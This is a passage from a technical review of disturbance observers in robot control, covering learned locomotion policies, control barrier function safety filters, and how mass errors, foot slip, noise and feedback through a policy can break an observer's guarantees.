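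d̂ also largely excludes the effect of a payload on the trunk, because the payload affects the leg joints mainly through the foot forces, which PACE supplies separately. If those forces are correct, d̂ contains only the effects of the trunk's changed motion and the errors of the simplified model. Better walking under a payload is therefore evidence about the whole controller, but it doesn't show that the observer measured and cancelled the weight.

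Han and colleagues compared four controllers. The baseline estimates properties of the robot and its surroundings from past sensor readings, and HIMLOCO, an earlier method, estimates them from the robot's response. The other two are the full version of PACE and a version without the extra policy input. The eleven simulated conditions were three payloads of up to 11 kilograms, three shifts of the centre of mass, and five patterns of motors weakened to 80%.

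| Controller | Average velocity error over 11 conditions | Recovery from an 80 N push | Largest payload on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.38 m/s | 204 ms | 7.5 kg |
| HIMLOCO | 0.20 m/s | 300 ms | not tested |
| PACE, subtraction only | 0.24 m/s | 144 ms | 11 kg |
| PACE, subtraction and policy input | 0.16 m/s | 72 ms | 11.5 kg |

Subtraction alone clearly improved on the baseline but did worse than HIMLOCO in ten of the eleven conditions. The full version, which also gives the policy the force estimate, did best in all eleven. On hardware, subtraction accounts for most of the increase in payload, from 7.5 to 11 kilograms, and the policy input added half a kilogram. Training had included at most 3 kilograms of added mass. The full version also walked off a 16-centimetre step in all five trials, while subtraction alone failed all five. On large rocks, however, subtraction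 alone succeeded four times and the full version three.

The 80-newton push acted sideways for 0.48 seconds while the simulated robot walked at 1 metre per second. Recovery time ran from the end of the push until the errors in speed and turning rate had stayed small for 0.12 seconds. The observer can't have cancelled most of this push, because at its gain of 1 per second its estimate reaches only 38% of a constant disturbance in 0.48 seconds. After the push ends, the estimate fades about as slowly as it grew, so the motors keep opposing a force that is no longer there. Han and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to the policy and the compensation together.

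They use this gain for every joint and condition, and acknowledge this as a limitation because a varying gain could balance speed and noise better. They also tried calculating the disturbance from reconstructed accelerations instead of using the observer. They trained a policy with that signal, but the real robot soon lost its balance and fell.

The proof for PACE bounds the estimate's error when the disturbance changes at a limited rate. It doesn't bound the robot's motion, because the policy keeps moving the joint targets and the proof places no condition on the policy. The payload and recovery figures are measurements, and no theorem extends them to other loads or pushes.

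### Adding compensation after training, or training with it

Both versions of PACE had the observer running throughout training. Other developers add the correction to a finished policy. Han and colleagues cite RL2AC (2024), which adds an adaptive controller to a trained policy for a legged robot. They argue that this creates a mismatch, because the policy learned to control the robot without the correction and then has to control it with the correction. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because none of their four controllers adds the subtraction only after training.

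Adding the correction after training works even when the policy can't be retrained. But it changes the torques that reach the motors, so push tests of the original policy no longer describe how the robot behaves. Training the policy with the correction avoids this mismatch but makes the policy depend on the observer. If the observer fails, for example because it loses its velocity measurement, the policy has to control a robot that behaves differently from the one it was trained on. In either case, feeding the estimate back can make the robot unstable.

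A neural network can also replace the observer's equations. Muhamad, Kusuma and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Locomotion Policy for Quadrupedal Robot With Deep Disturbance Observer*, trained a network to approximate a four-legged robot's inverse model, which gives the inputs that would produce an observed motion. They trained all their networks under nominal conditions, then tested them without further tuning under uncertain conditions in a second simulator and on a real robot. The robot followed velocity commands better than with a baseline method. However, a momentum observer's error bound follows from its equations, so it doesn't apply to a network that only approximates them.

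### Letting a network predict part of the disturbance

A network can instead work alongside an observer. *Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to land a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), whose downwash pushes back on it harder near the ground. The network predicts the disturbance from position, velocity and the previous command, and an extended state observer estimates whatever the prediction misses. Both outputs feed a conventional PD controller. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on flights recorded with the observer alone, using the observer's estimates as the correct answers.

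The network can hinder the observer as well as help it. If f is the disturbance, expressed as an acceleration, and f_N is the network's prediction, the observer has to estimate the remainder f − f_N. When the prediction changes abruptly, the remainder also changes quickly, and the observer's estimate lags. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the network's *Lipschitz constant* L, the maximum ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. They enforce this limit during training by rescaling the weights of each layer.

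The limit matters because the network and the observer form a loop. Larger errors make the drone's position and velocity change faster. The prediction then changes faster too, and this can increase the observer's error. The proof captures the loop in one inequality:

rate of change of the remainder ≤ D + L × (c + λ × tracking error + observer error)

Here D is the fastest rate at which the true disturbance changes. The constant c depends on the planned trajectory and on a limit on how fast the command changes, while λ depends on the control gains. The errors appear only in the term with L, so a smaller L weakens the loop. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the controller and the observer reduce their errors faster than the loop increases them, all the errors eventually stay within a fixed bound.

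A small L is therefore not enough. The gains must also satisfy two further inequalities, and the true disturbance must change at a limited rate. To show that a landing is safe, one would also need to know the size of the bound and compare it with the drone's distance from the ground.

The flight tests show how much performance can vary under the same theorem. The table gives altitude errors in centimetres, averaged over five flights. The errors for the two landings are measured after the drone has settled, and the error for the fast flight is the root-mean-square error.

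| Controller | Landing as in training | Landing beside a slope | Fast flight near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD only | 10.95 | – | 4.08 |
| PD and network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| PD and observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| PD, network and observer | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |
| The same, retrained on 30 seconds of the new flights | – | – | 0.89 |

The combination was by far the most accurate in the familiar setting, but the plain observer did better in both unfamiliar ones until Zhang and colleagues retrained the network. Lowering L from 1.0 to 0.5 cut the combination's error beside the slope to 0.63 centimetres but raised its error in the familiar landing to 0.71 centimetres. In the fast flight, the network without an observer did worse than PD alone. The observer limits the error caused by a wrong prediction but doesn't eliminate it.

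Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, let a trained policy correct what an observer misses on a six-joint arm. They limit the policy's torque, so that even a badly wrong output can't destabilise the arm. The permitted torque is

(c/γ) × (e² − r²)

and zero when the error e is below r. The error combines joint angles and speeds in one number, and r is the target of 0.05. The constant c measures how strongly the underlying controller reduces the error, and γ how strongly an uncorrected disturbance increases it.

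With the constants Kim and colleagues used, the policy could add only about 0.04 newton-metres at an error of 0.1, but the remaining disturbances reached the scale of newton-metres. They therefore multiplied the limit by 3.5 and capped it at 3 newton-metres. By their formula, this raises the guaranteed error bound from 0.05 to about 0.79. The formula also allows only 0.012 newton-metres for what the observer misses. Because c and γ are percentiles of simulated data, some states can violate the inequality the guarantee depends on.

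The real arm's average error on a circular path fell from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres over ten trials. The policy also reduced the tracking error by 38% when a machine shook the arm's base, a disturbance that training had not included.

### Putting the estimate into a safety condition

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe. If a robot must not approach a person faster than 1 metre per second, h can be 1 − v, where v is its speed towards the person. The filter accepts an action if

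ḣ ≥ −αh

and otherwise substitutes the closest action that satisfies this condition. The positive number α sets how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set. At the edge h is zero, so the condition doesn't let it fall any further. A robot that starts safe therefore stays safe, provided that the filter calculates ḣ correctly.

An external force upsets that calculation. Let ḣ = a + b, where a is the part that the model predicts from the state and the action, and b is the effect of the disturbance. In the example, a force F towards the person gives b = −F/m for a robot of mass m. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, estimate b directly from h:

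b̂ = kh − ξ, with ξ̇ = k(a + b̂)

The rate of change of b̂ is kḣ − k(a + b̂). Since ḣ = a + b, this equals k(b − b̂), the same rule as in the momentum observer. The filter then uses the estimate and a margin σ:

a + b̂ ≥ −αh + σ

Adding the observer's error, b − b̂, to both sides gives

ḣ ≥ −αh + σ + (b − b̂)

As long as the error is no larger than σ, the original condition holds and the robot stays safe.

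The margin therefore has to cover the largest possible error. If b never changes faster than B, the bound derived for the momentum observer applies again. The error starts at some value e₀ and eventually stays within B/k, so a margin equal to the larger of |e₀| and B/k is always enough. A large initial error makes this wasteful, because the error soon fades while the margin stays. Alan and colleagues prove that σ = B/k is also enough if k is greater than α and the robot starts far enough inside the safe set:

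h at the start ≥ (|e₀| − B/k) / (k − α)

The paper illustrates the choice with a simulated truck that follows a car at 20 metres per second on a road of unknown slope. The required gap is 5 metres plus two seconds of travel, or 45 metres, and h is the distance beyond that. The initial error is 10 metres per second, and B/k is 1. With a margin of 10, the truck stays safe but eventually keeps 36 to 44 metres more than it needs. With a margin of 1, the extra distance is at most 8 metres, but a truck that starts exactly at the required gap gets too close while the observer is still converging, so it has to start about 11 metres further back.

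In *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Daş and Murray (2022) had earlier subtracted an error bound that shrinks with time, so the filter becomes less cautious as the observer converges. Their bound shrinks more slowly than the one in the later proof. If the initial error is ten times B/k, their bound after 2/k seconds is 3.8 times B/k, while the later one is 2.2 times B/k. They tested the method in simulations of a car's cruise control and a Segway.

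### The assumed limit on how fast the force changes

The guarantee depends on B being correct, and no observer can determine B in advance. The filter has to reserve enough force to cover the observer's error bound. At a gain of 3 per second, that is 33 newtons for the person who leans on the robot harder and harder, but 2,000 newtons for the shove that reaches 60 newtons in ten milliseconds. The feet can't provide anything close to 2,000 newtons on a slippery floor, so no action satisfies the condition.

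For such a shove, it is better to leave out the observer and assume the largest force, which requires a reserve of 60 newtons. With the observer, the reserve in undisturbed motion is the force's fastest rate of change divided by the observer's gain. At a gain of 3 per second, this is below 60 newtons only if the force changes by less than 180 newtons per second, which means it takes at least a third of a second to reach 60 newtons. Barrier functions with an observer therefore suit payloads, slopes and steady pulls better than blows. Worst-case barrier functions, some of them learned by training against an adversary, don't need a limit on how fast the force changes.

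Other forms of the proof make the same assumption. *Disturbance Observer-Parameterized Control Barrier Function with Adaptive Safety Bounds* (2024) assumes that the disturbance varies slowly, with a known limit on its rate of change. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022) subtracts half the squared observer error from a scaled barrier function and proves that the result stays positive. The condition that the filter enforces then includes the square of the rate limit.

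Alan and colleagues also let the control input take any value, which motors and foot friction don't allow. Their theorem assumes that the filter always finds an admissible action, and anyone applying the theorem to a robot would have to prove this separately.

### A manipulator whose inner controller nobody can change

Many commercial arms have a torque controller that the user can neither inspect nor modify. The user sends joint velocities, which the arm follows with varying accuracy. In *Disturbance Compensation for Safe Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems with Closed Architecture*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add an observer and a safety filter outside this controller. They model each joint's acceleration as a constant times the commanded velocity and treat everything else, including gravity, payload, external forces and the unknown controller, as disturbance.

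They tested the method on a PUMA 500 arm with a virtual wall that its wrist must not cross. Here h is the distance y to the wall. A force changes y only through the acceleration ÿ, so the filter needs a condition that contains ÿ:

ÿ + 2γẏ + γ²y ≥ 0

With γ = 10 per second, the arm may approach the wall but has to slow down in time. The filter calculates ÿ from the model, adds the estimated disturbance and subtracts a margin for the observer's error. The proof requires a limit on how fast the disturbance changes and a starting state that satisfies the conditions on y and ẏ.

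The arm carried payloads of 1, 1.5 and 2 kilograms. For comparison, the experiment used an alternative observer that estimates the disturbance's effect on the barrier function, as Alan and colleagues do.

| Safety filter | Smallest distance to the wall | With the alternative observer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, no estimate | 5.9 mm | – |
| With the estimate, no margin | −0.4 mm | −0.6 mm |
| With the estimate and a margin | 26.1 mm | 56.8 mm |

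Without an estimate, the filter never let the arm cross the wall, but the clearance varied with the payload, so the result depended on the loads tested. Adding the estimate made the behaviour consistent across payloads but let the arm cross the wall slightly. The margin restored the clearance, and the direct estimate of the disturbance needed a smaller margin.

The weak point is how Zhang, Chen and colleagues derived the margin. They took the fastest change in the observer's recorded output as the limit on how fast the true disturbance can change. An observer smooths the signal it follows, so apart from noise its output can't change faster than the disturbance and usually changes more slowly. A sudden blow changes the force almost instantly but produces only a moderate slope in the estimate. The proof is valid for any disturbance within the limit, but the recordings can't establish that a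 new push will stay within it. The clearances in the table are measurements for three payloads.

### Reinforcement learning behind a filter

A safety filter can also protect a robot while its policy is still learning. In *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2024), the policy outputs an action, the filter corrects it if necessary, and training uses the corrected action. A second network learns the persistent errors of the robot's model, while a disturbance observer handles the remaining disturbances, such as wind.

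Kalaria and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or push objects without entering hazards. They introduced 50% errors into the robots' models and added a wind that kept changing direction. Policies trained with both corrections earned more reward than those trained with either one alone. All the policies trained with a target of at most 25 unsafe time steps per 2,000-step episode, so even those that earned more reward may still enter hazards.

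The wind also shows how demanding the assumption about rates can be. The wind on the simulated car had a strength of 2.5 metres per second squared and turned five times a second. To guarantee an error below a tenth of that strength, a first-order observer would need a gain of more than 300 per second.

In the hardware test, a small racing car drove back and forth between two points in a 4.2-metre square with a hazard in the middle. It had first learned to drive in a simulator, ignoring the hazard, and then trained for ten minutes in the real arena.

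| Method | Average travel time | Unsafe time steps per trip |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier function | 5.42 s | 146.1 |
| Barrier function with learned model | 3.42 s | 7.33 |
| Barrier function with observer | 3.47 s | 2.60 |
| Barrier function with both | 3.37 s | 2.07 |

The filter removed almost all the violations and also made the car faster. The observer contributed more to safety than the learned model. The best version was still in violation for about two time steps per trip, whereas a barrier function whose assumptions held would have allowed none. Kalaria and colleagues list a bound on the observer's error as an input to their algorithm, but the filter condition they print uses only the estimate, with no margin for that error.

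## Where learned controllers break the observer's assumptions

A momentum observer takes the motor torque as an input, so its equations hold for a neural network as well as for any other controller, as long as the model and the measurements are exact. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) uses such an observer to detect when the fingers of a robot hand touch an object, and describes the residual as a filtered copy of the external torque "under exact model dynamics". On the real hand, a signal from the touch sensors also counts as contact.

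Learned controllers make exactness harder to achieve. Some also react to the residual, so an error in the estimate can change the robot's motion, which in turn can make the error larger.

### Disturbances that change slowly

The bound D/K on the observer's error holds only if the disturbance changes at a limited rate. Footfalls violate this condition, because the ground's load on a leg rises from zero to half the robot's weight or more within a few hundredths of a second. Many model-based controllers plan each footfall in advance, so their observers can at least subtract the planned ground forces. A learned policy usually outputs only joint targets, without a plan for when each foot will land or how much weight it will carry.

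*CARO* leaves the ground forces in the residual and proves a bound for an observer that a computer updates in steps. If the disturbance never changes by more than β from one step to the next, the error eventually stays within

aβ/(1 − a), where a = 1 − gain × time step

With a gain of 2 per second and a time step of 0.02 seconds, a is 0.96 and the error bound is 24β. If a footfall adds 5 newton-metres of torque to a knee within one time step, the bound is at least 120 newton-metres, which is too loose to be useful, as it was for the ten-millisecond shove.

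The actual error is smaller, though still large. Suppose a leg stands for half a second and swings for half a second, and the observer gain is 3 per second. Solving the observer's equation for this on-off load gives a residual that varies between 18% and 82% of the load. The residual is at 18% at each touchdown, so it is wrong by 82% of the load. Han and colleagues acknowledge that classical guarantees don't necessarily cover step-like contact.

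A simple test is to let the robot walk untouched and record the residual at each point of the stride. The residual's variation from one stride to the next determines the smallest push the observer can detect. The tester should then apply a known force at several points of the stride, since a push that coincides with a footfall is harder to detect.

### Motor torque that matches the command

The proofs also assume that the observer receives the torque the motors actually deliver. A policy often sets a target that the joint will never reach, because it can command torque only through the gap between the target and the measured angle. With the knee gain of 99 newton-metres per radian used on the G1, a target 34° beyond the measured angle commands about 59 newton-metres. If the motor delivers only 49 but the observer is given 59, the residual contains a false disturbance of 10 newton-metres.

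*CARO* uses the commanded torque, and its formula for the residual includes the motor's tracking error as a separate term that the observer can't remove. This error depends on the action. A motor at 80% strength adds a false torque equal to 20% of the commanded torque, so the estimate is worst when the policy commands the most torque, for example during recovery from a shove.

Joint friction adds a different error. If friction is 2 newton-metres, its contribution to the residual jumps by 4 newton-metres each time the joint reverses direction. *Simultaneous Collision Detection and Force Estimation for Dynamic Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) includes a separate friction term in the equation of motion, which helps to the extent that the friction model is accurate.

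Engineers can check the torque by locking a joint against a torque sensor and replaying the commands from a hard recovery. The small commands from slow movements would never reach the motor's limits.

### An accurate mass model

An error in the assumed mass looks like a force. Suppose that a robot carries an extra mass Δm that its model omits, while an external force F acts on it. For vertical motion with acceleration a, counting upwards as positive, the residual settles towards

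F − Δm × (g + a)

*A Stability Analysis for the Acceleration-based Robust Position Control of Robot Manipulators* (2019) similarly splits the disturbance on a robot arm into an external part and an inertia error multiplied by acceleration.

If a robot stands still with an unmodelled load of 3 kilograms, the residual corresponds to a downward force of 3 × 9.81, or about 29 newtons. A person pressing down on the unloaded robot with a steady 29 newtons, at the point where the load's centre of mass would be, produces the same residual. Both forces act through the same Jacobian, so all 35 entries of the G1's residual agree, and no processing of that residual can separate the two cases.

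The load and the push differ only when the robot accelerates. At an upward acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the load's contribution rises to 32 newtons while the push stays at 29. Walking produces such accelerations, but a slow observer suppresses their effect. If the body moves 2 centimetres above and below its average height twice a second, the load's contribution varies by about 9.5 newtons either way. At a gain of 3 per second, only about 2 newtons of this variation reach the residual, less than the 5 newtons of velocity noise calculated earlier for the same gain. The 1 Hz filter that Lyu and colleagues use would leave about half a newton.

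The difference between a person's pull and a load matters because a person can let go at any moment, while a load stays and makes the robot harder to stop. Lyu and colleagues hung weights from the real G1's hand to represent the downward forces of 10 to 40 newtons used in simulation. A hanging weight is equivalent to a constant force while the hand is still, but if the hand accelerates upwards at 5 metres per second squared, a 4-kilogram weight pulls with 59 newtons instead of 39.

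Mistaking unmodelled effects for external forces also matters for robots that respond to people. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026) uses a momentum-based method to estimate the force between a robot guide dog and its user, and acknowledges that the method can make this mistake. The robot could then respond to a pull that the user never made.

Zeng and colleagues used simulation to measure how wrong masses affect the estimator's error. They kept the estimator's model fixed and made the simulated robot 20% lighter or heavier, scaling its inertia to match. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated vertical force on the hand, in newtons.

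| Estimator | Correct masses | Robot 20% lighter | Robot 20% heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum observer and pseudoinverse | 3.8 | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| Momentum observer and physical limits on contact forces | 1.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| The same with a neural correction | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The horizontal errors of the version with physical limits barely changed, which is consistent with an error in weight. The neural correction removed most of the vertical error, but its training data came from all three mass settings, so the low errors show that a network can learn these particular mismatches, not how it would handle a different one. On the real robot, a force sensor at the hand showed errors of 4 to 5 newtons while the robot turned a valve in place and about 6.4 newtons while it also moved around, with a commanded force of about 18 newtons.

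Plotting the vertical residual against acceleration while the robot squats and rises can distinguish a load from a steady push. A load gives a sloping line whose steepness equals the extra mass, while a steady push gives a flat line. The robot has to move slowly enough for the observer to follow. Force sensors at the contact can also show directly whether the force comes from a load or a push.

### Known contacts and base velocity

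The observer needs the velocity of the robot's base to calculate momentum. Many legged robots infer it from the movement of their legs, assuming that a foot on the ground stays still. *GAIT* (2026), which presents a learned estimator of this kind, states that conventional methods can degrade significantly when a foot slips. *TACOS* (2026), a study of foothold planning, identifies soft and deforming ground as other causes of this problem.

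Training usually discourages slipping but doesn't rule it out. Under the reward that Lyu and colleagues use, a policy can slip often and still score well, because a standing foot that slides at 0.3 metres per second subtracts 0.009 points per step, while perfect tracking of the commanded speed adds 2.

When a push makes a robot's feet slip, the observer can fail to detect the push. Suppose a 35-kilogram robot and its feet slide forwards at 0.3 metres per second. An estimator that assumes the feet are stationary will underestimate the robot's velocity by 0.3 metres per second. With an observer gain of 3 per second, this error adds a false backward force of up to 3 × 35 × 0.3 = 31.5 newtons to the force estimate, which could cancel a real push of the same size. The false force fades if the slip continues at a constant speed.

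Estimators can try to detect slips and correct the errors they cause. *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator that calculates a slip level from the speed of each foot classified as touching the ground, and uses a neural network to make the correction. If the classification stays wrong for many steps, the slip level becomes misleading and the correction becomes less accurate.

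Using a laser scanner or the fixed-base model of *CARO* avoids the assumption that the foot is stationary, but the fixed-base model's error can dominate the residual when the body accelerates hard. An evaluator can test either approach by walking the robot over a slippery sheet while cameras track its true motion. If no one is touching the robot, any change in the residual when the feet start to slip is an error.

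### Noise that is independent of the action

Engineers usually calculate the noise in an estimate as if it were independent of the controller. In a learned controller, the same noisy joint speeds feed the observer, the policy and the PD loop, so noise changes the torque and moves the robot. If the estimate contains 5 newtons of noise and the policy applies three newtons for each newton estimated, it applies 15 newtons in response to noise alone. Averaging the sensor readings can't fully remove the effect, because the noise has actually moved the robot. Stronger actions can also create more noise, for instance when hard footfalls shake the sensors.

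Vibration was a problem when *CARO* transferred its policy from simulation to a real Lite3. Giving the policy the last five observations instead of one was critical for reducing the vibration. This is consistent with noise passing through the policy, although flexible parts and delays can also cause vibration.

One check is to record the robot walking while nothing pushes or pulls on it, and test whether the policy's actions predict the residual a moment later. If they do, the estimate contains errors that depend on the action, and a noise level measured on a motionless robot will be too low.

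### A controller without hidden memory

Stability proofs usually describe the robot by its current position and velocity, plus the observer's internal variables. A controller with memory adds variables to this description. Han and colleagues, for example, pass 40 steps of 117 numbers each to a network that compresses them into 18 numbers for the policy. Recurrent networks store their memory internally.

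When a controller has memory, two robots in the same posture with the same residual can respond differently to a push, for example if one has been standing quietly and the other has just recovered from a shove. The controller's memory doesn't affect the observer's error equation, but a proof about the robot's response doesn't apply if it ignores that memory, and a claim about starting states has to include the memory's contents.

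In simulation, the policy in *CARO* received a single observation that included the base's linear velocity, but on the real robot it received five observations without that velocity. The simulated success rates therefore come from a different controller than the one on the robot, which affects how well they predict the robot's performance.

Memory is easy to test in simulation. The tester copies one state of the robot several times, fills the policy's memory in each copy with data from a different path to that state, and applies the same push to every copy.

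### Feedback through the policy

The errors described so far become more serious when the controller uses the estimate. A body of mass m that moves along a line is enough to show why. Let v be its speed, u the motor force and d the external force:

mv̇ = u + d, with u = −bv − cr

The constant b provides damping, r is the residual, and c sets how strongly the controller responds to the residual. At c = 1, the controller cancels the estimated force exactly.

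Suppose the observer assumes a mass αm instead of m. It then calculates the disturbance as αmv̇ − u, and its residual follows

ṙ = K(αmv̇ − u − r)

When d is constant and the speed has settled, v̇ is zero and r = −u = d, so the estimate is exact whatever mass value the observer uses. Calibrating with a steady horizontal pull would therefore not reveal an error in that value.

Substituting for u gives two linked equations:

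v̇ = −(b/m)v − (c/m)r + d/m

ṙ = K[(1 − α)bv + ((1 − α)c − 1)r + αd]

A linear system of two variables is stable if the determinant of its coefficients is positive and the sum of the diagonal coefficients is negative. Here the determinant is Kb/m, which is always positive for positive K and b. The sum is negative if

b/m + K(1 + (α − 1)c) > 0

With the correct mass, α = 1 and c disappears from the condition. The controller and the observer can then be designed separately, and the combination is stable if each part is. This is the *separation principle*. It fails when the mass is wrong, because c stays in the condition.

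For b/m = 2 per second, α = 0.5 and c = 3, the condition becomes 2 − 0.5K > 0. The loop is unstable above K = 4 per second, although the observer alone is stable at every positive gain. At K = 10, an oscillation doubles in size about every half second.

The cause is a false force that reinforces itself. If the residual contains an error of 1 newton, the controller pushes back with 3. The observer assumes half the true mass, so the body's acceleration accounts for only 1.5 of those 3 newtons. The observer attributes the other 1.5 to an external force in the direction of the original error, so the controller pushes harder. Damping and a slow observer can contain this growth, but with a fast observer the error keeps growing despite the damping.

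| Assumed mass ÷ true mass (α) | Response to the estimate (c) | Stable observer gains when b/m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | all |
| 0.8 | 3 | all |
| 0.8 | 6 | below 10 per second |
| 0.5 | 1 | all |
| 0.5 | 3 | below 4 per second |
| 0.5 | 4 | below 2 per second |

A weak motor has a similar effect. If it delivers 80% of the commanded force, α in the bracket becomes 0.8α and the damping falls by a fifth. *A Guide to Design Disturbance Observer based Motion Control Systems* (Sariyildiz and Ohnishi, 2021) uses the same combined ratio of mass and motor strength for a conventional controller.

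Overstating the mass isn't a safe remedy. *Stability of Digital Robust Motion Control Systems with Disturbance Observer* (Sariyildiz, 2025) analyses a motor whose controller subtracts the full estimate (c = 1) and updates it at fixed time steps. The limit on the gain is 2/(α × time step). At 50 updates per second, overstating the mass by a factor of two halves this limit from the observer's own 100 per second to 50.

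Whether overestimating or underestimating the mass is more dangerous also depends on the task. In Sariyildiz and Ohnishi's experiments with a linear motor, a larger assumed mass made position control more stable but noisier. When the motor pressed against an aluminium box to hold a set force, a smaller assumed mass was better. *Stability and Robustness of Disturbance Observer based Motion Control Systems* (2019) adds that overestimating inertia becomes more harmful as the force-control gain rises.

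### Measuring the response of a trained network

For a policy, c corresponds to its local slope with respect to the estimate, meaning how much the motor torque changes when the residual changes slightly. Anyone with the network's weights can compute this slope by automatic differentiation, which training already uses to adjust the weights. Lyu and colleagues' network is built from smooth functions, so the slope exists everywhere.

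The calculation has to include the PD loop. Suppose the estimated disturbance at the elbow rises by 2 newton-metres and the network moves the elbow's target by 0.43 radians, or 25°, against it. With a gain of 14 newton-metres per radian, this adds 6 newton-metres of torque, so c is 6/2 = 3. If the policy receives several past estimates, its response to a slow change is the sum of the slopes for all of them.

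Training could plausibly produce slopes above 1, because it rewards the outcome and doesn't require the policy to treat the estimate as a force in newtons. At a gain of 3 per second, a policy would have to multiply the estimate by almost four to fully oppose the short 60-newton push.

On the G1, c becomes a matrix of 29 rows and 35 columns, one row per motor and one column per entry of the residual. The slopes change with posture and with which feet are on the ground, so a single favourable value is not enough to show that the loop is stable. A practical check is to disturb a simulated walk slightly and measure whether the deviation shrinks from one stride to the next. Repeating this with different payloads, motor strengths and observer gains would show how close the loop is to instability, but only for small deviations from the walks tested.

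Another test does not require the network's weights. The tester replaces the estimate fed to the policy with a small artificial oscillation and measures how much of it appears in the observer's output. If the observer's model is exact, none does. In the example with α = 0.5 and c = 3, a 1-newton oscillation at the critical frequency returns in phase at 0.9 newtons for K = 3 and at 1.25 newtons for K = 10. An oscillation that returns in phase and larger than it started will grow when the estimate is reconnected to the policy.

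These tests should include filters too. Adding the 1 Hz filter from Lyu and colleagues' controller to the example raises the limit on K from 4 to just under 6, because the filter weakens the response at the oscillation frequency. In other loops, the delay from a filter can lower the limit.

### A humanoid that fell at a higher bandwidth

A simulation by Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Three-Level Whole-Body Disturbance Rejection Control Framework for Dynamic Motions*, shows how a faster observer can make a robot fall. Their controller is model-based and contains no learned policy. It works in three stages:

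1. A planner calculates the robot's motion and ground forces as if there were no disturbance.
2. An extended state observer estimates the disturbance, and a second planner adjusts the ground forces accordingly.
3. An optimiser calculates the motor torques from an equation of motion that includes the estimate.

Li and colleagues reduced the torque of a simulated humanoid's right knee by 30%. With a standard extended state observer at a bandwidth of 100, the robot stayed upright, and its height typically differed from the target by 18 millimetres. At a bandwidth of 300, it fell as soon as the controller started. With a version of the observer that fits the estimate to a short window of recent measurements, the robot stayed upright at both bandwidths, with height errors of 13 and 14 millimetres.

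Li and colleagues attribute the fall to noise. Their observer corrects its disturbance estimate by the position error times the cube of the bandwidth, so tripling the bandwidth makes this correction 27 times as strong. The observer's own equations are stable at both bandwidths with the 1,000 updates per second they used. The fall therefore came from using the estimate, but the experiment doesn't show that a model error destabilised the loop as in the example above. Repeating the run at 300 without noise would help separate the effect of noise from that of model error. Li and colleagues also describe the comparison as between their new controller and its two-level predecessor, so the observer may not have been the only difference.

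The result doesn't transfer directly to learned controllers. Noise can leave an optimiser without a valid solution, whereas a network always returns an action. That action can still be bad, so raising the observer's bandwidth is still risky.

Li and colleagues also propose limiting the size of the estimate before the controller uses it. In the one-dimensional example, this limit would stop an oscillation from growing indefinitely, because the controller would never receive an estimate above the maximum. A walking robot might still fall before the oscillation reached that limit.

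### Training with the observer in the loop

The usual reply to these concerns is that the policy can adapt to the observer if the two run together throughout training, as they do in Han and colleagues' work and in *CARO*. The advantage is that training tends to remove any response to the estimate that makes the simulated robot oscillate or fall, because such responses earn less reward. The policy also trains with the errors in the observer's model present. *CARO*, for instance, used a crude approximation of the Coriolis terms during training because its simulator didn't provide them.

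This shows that the combination works under conditions that training sampled often, but not that it is stable under a larger mismatch. If the one-dimensional model described the whole body of Han and colleagues' 11.6-kilogram robot, the 3-kilogram limit on added mass would have kept α above 0.79 in training, and a policy with c = 3 would have been stable at every observer gain. With the 11.5-kilogram payload from the hardware test, α would be 0.5 and the limit of 4 per second would apply, but nothing in training would have penalised the policy for instability beyond that limit.

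The real robot did carry that payload, with an observer gain of 1 per second, and *CARO* used a gain of 2. Low gains may have kept both loops stable. The example can't confirm this, because both observers work on the joints and their mass errors differ from the error in the robot's total mass.

*CARO* also shows how far adaptation can extend beyond training. With the base at three times its normal mass, the policy completed 64.5% of simulated runs, compared with 36.4% for RMA, a method that infers the robot's properties from past observations. The success rate doesn't show whether the other runs failed because the motors were too weak or because the feedback loop became unstable. Repeating the failed runs at several observer gains would help to distinguish these causes. *CARO* states that its error bound "does not establish the stability of the complete learned closed-loop system".

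## Sensors and checks that do not share the controller's errors

If a joint encoder slips by two degrees, the policy, the PD loop and the momentum observer all receive the same wrong angle. The observer then calculates gravity for a posture the robot isn't in, so its residual shows a force that doesn't exist. A policy that uses the residual responds to that force. Comparing the policy's behaviour with the observer's output would not reveal the fault, because both depend on the encoder.

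Two signals are independent to the extent that no single fault corrupts both. A fault that does corrupt both is a *common cause*, and even a rare one can account for most failures of a combined system. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pushes. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same push about once in 10,000 pushes. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a shared fault, both miss about 11 pushes in 10,000, and the shared fault causes 10 of them. A third detector with the same weakness would hardly help. Anyone who claims that detectors are independent therefore has to specify which faults the claim covers.

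### What each sensor measures and what it shares

The table compares the main sources of information about external forces. The figures are typical of commercial equipment, except for the errors given for the first two rows.

| Source | What it measures | Speed and error | What it shares with the policy or observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | Motor torque, through an assumed torque constant | 100 Hz or more; below 10% for soft contact on one test joint | Joint encoders, mass model, torque constant |
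| Joint torque sensor | Torque between gearbox and link | About 1,000 Hz; about 0.5 Nm per joint after subtracting the arm's own motion | Joint encoders, mass model |
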